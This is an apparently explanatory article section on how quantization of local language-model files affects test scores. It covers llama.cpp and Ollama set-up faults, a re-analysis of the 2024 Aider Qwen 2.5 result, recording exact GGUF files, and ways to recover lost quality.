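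**Missing software support.** Migdał needed a llama.cpp version from August 16, 2026, because earlier ones do not work with Qwen3.8 27B. Some files need a modified program. For example, kdqemre warns that standard llama.cpp can't run the 2-bit file with rotated weights in *Qwen3.8-27B-RQ2_K_L-GGUF*. A program that loads such a file but skips a step can produce nonsense, and Prejzner suspected this had happened with the SpinQuant version of Bielik.

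Los Techies found that several reasoning models ran out of time before writing any code. A prefix that turns reasoning off fixed this for two Qwen3 models but had no effect on Qwen3.5. In a test with a time limit, a small file that fits in the graphics card's memory can score higher than a better file that is too large to fit.

Programs that choose these settings for the user make such faults harder to find, a criticism that point.free's *Open weights are not open source* makes of Ollama. The most useful check is to run the original model, or the Q8_0 file, with exactly the same set-up. If it fails in the same way, quantization is not the cause.

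### The Aider result of 2024

In November 2024 Paul Gauthier, the developer of the coding assistant Aider, ran several versions of Qwen 2.5 32B through his code-editing test. Willison (2024) reported the widely shared results in *Quantization matters*. The original weights and a 16-bit copy in Ollama each solved 71.4 percent of the tasks, while Ollama's Q4_K_M file solved 53.4 percent.

The percentages match 95 and 71 of 133 tasks, a gap far too large for chance. It is also far larger than other testers have found at 4 bits for models of this size, which suggests a fault in the set-up. The most likely cause is the context window. A forum user, lynx, who ran Aider with Ollama, noticed that Aider showed a window of 32,768 tokens while Ollama received only 2,048. A few days after Gauthier's result, Aider (2024) raised its default for Ollama models to 8,000 tokens, and a February 2025 release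 made it adjust the window to the length of the chat.

A short context window can explain the difference only if the two runs used different settings, because the 16-bit copy also ran in Ollama and lost nothing. The release notes don't mention the test, and Willison's post still gives the original scores, so neither source has a corrected score for the Q4_K_M file. The 18-point gap is therefore poor evidence of how much quality is lost at 4 bits, but there is no sound basis for replacing it with a smaller number.

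### Recording the exact file

A name such as "Qwen3.6 27B, 3-bit" can refer to more than one file. *Qwen 3.6 27B GGUF Quality Benchmark* (oobabooga, 2026) lists 87 files of that model from seven publishers. For Gemma 4 31B, localbench compared 53 files from four publishers. Their Q8_0 files were identical, but at lower precision every file from either of two publishers was worse than another publisher's file of the same size or smaller. One of Unsloth's 3-bit files was further from the original model than its 2-bit file of the same size.

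Even the publisher and full file name are not enough to identify a tested file. Most of the files Migdał tested have been unavailable since Unsloth's update of August 19, so nobody can repeat his measurements exactly. Someone who chooses the 2-bit file because of his results will now download a different file from the one he tested.

A test record should include the file's checksum, a short code computed from its contents that changes if any bit does. It should also give the publisher, file size, download date, program version, template, context size and cache precision. Keeping a copy of the file is safer still. ISTA-DASLab publishes the importance matrix and the quantization type it chose for each weight matrix, so others can at least see how it made each file.

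### What to do when a version fails

The number of broken answers helps in choosing a remedy. If most of the lost tasks ended in loops or at the token limit, a repetition penalty, a lower reasoning effort or a higher token limit may recover some of them without changing the model file. Wrong answers in complete, well-formed text require a different file or model.

**More bits for sensitive layers.** At the same 8.4 GB, ISTA-DASLab's file scored 8.6 points higher than Unsloth's on GPQA Diamond and 4.6 higher on LiveCodeBench. Both publishers vary the bits from layer to layer, so the difference comes from how well they chose the bits and rounded the weights. ISTA-DASLab first stores each weight matrix in every candidate format, then searches for the combination that does the least damage within the total size. A user can get some of this benefit by picking another publisher's file, or an M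 type instead of an S type. If there is no memory left, using more bits means shortening the context or storing the cache at lower precision.

**Better calibration data.** According to Sagrista's *GGUF quantization guide*, the importance matrix helps most at 3 bits and below, so a low-bit file made without one is the first thing to replace. Kurtić and colleagues found that random tokens were good enough to calibrate the 8B model at 8 bits but lowered accuracy at 4 bits, where real text was needed. Someone who makes the file can calibrate it on text from their own work, as Nari Labs did with coding sessions. If that text includes the test tasks, the model will do better on the test than in later use.

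If the large model needs more bits per weight than the card has room for, the remaining choice is a smaller model at 5 to 8 bits. Its cache is often smaller too, which leaves more room for context. The user should then run the same tasks on the smaller model and compare its answers with those of the quantized large model, task by task. This comparison doesn't need the large model's 16-bit original, which would not fit on the card.
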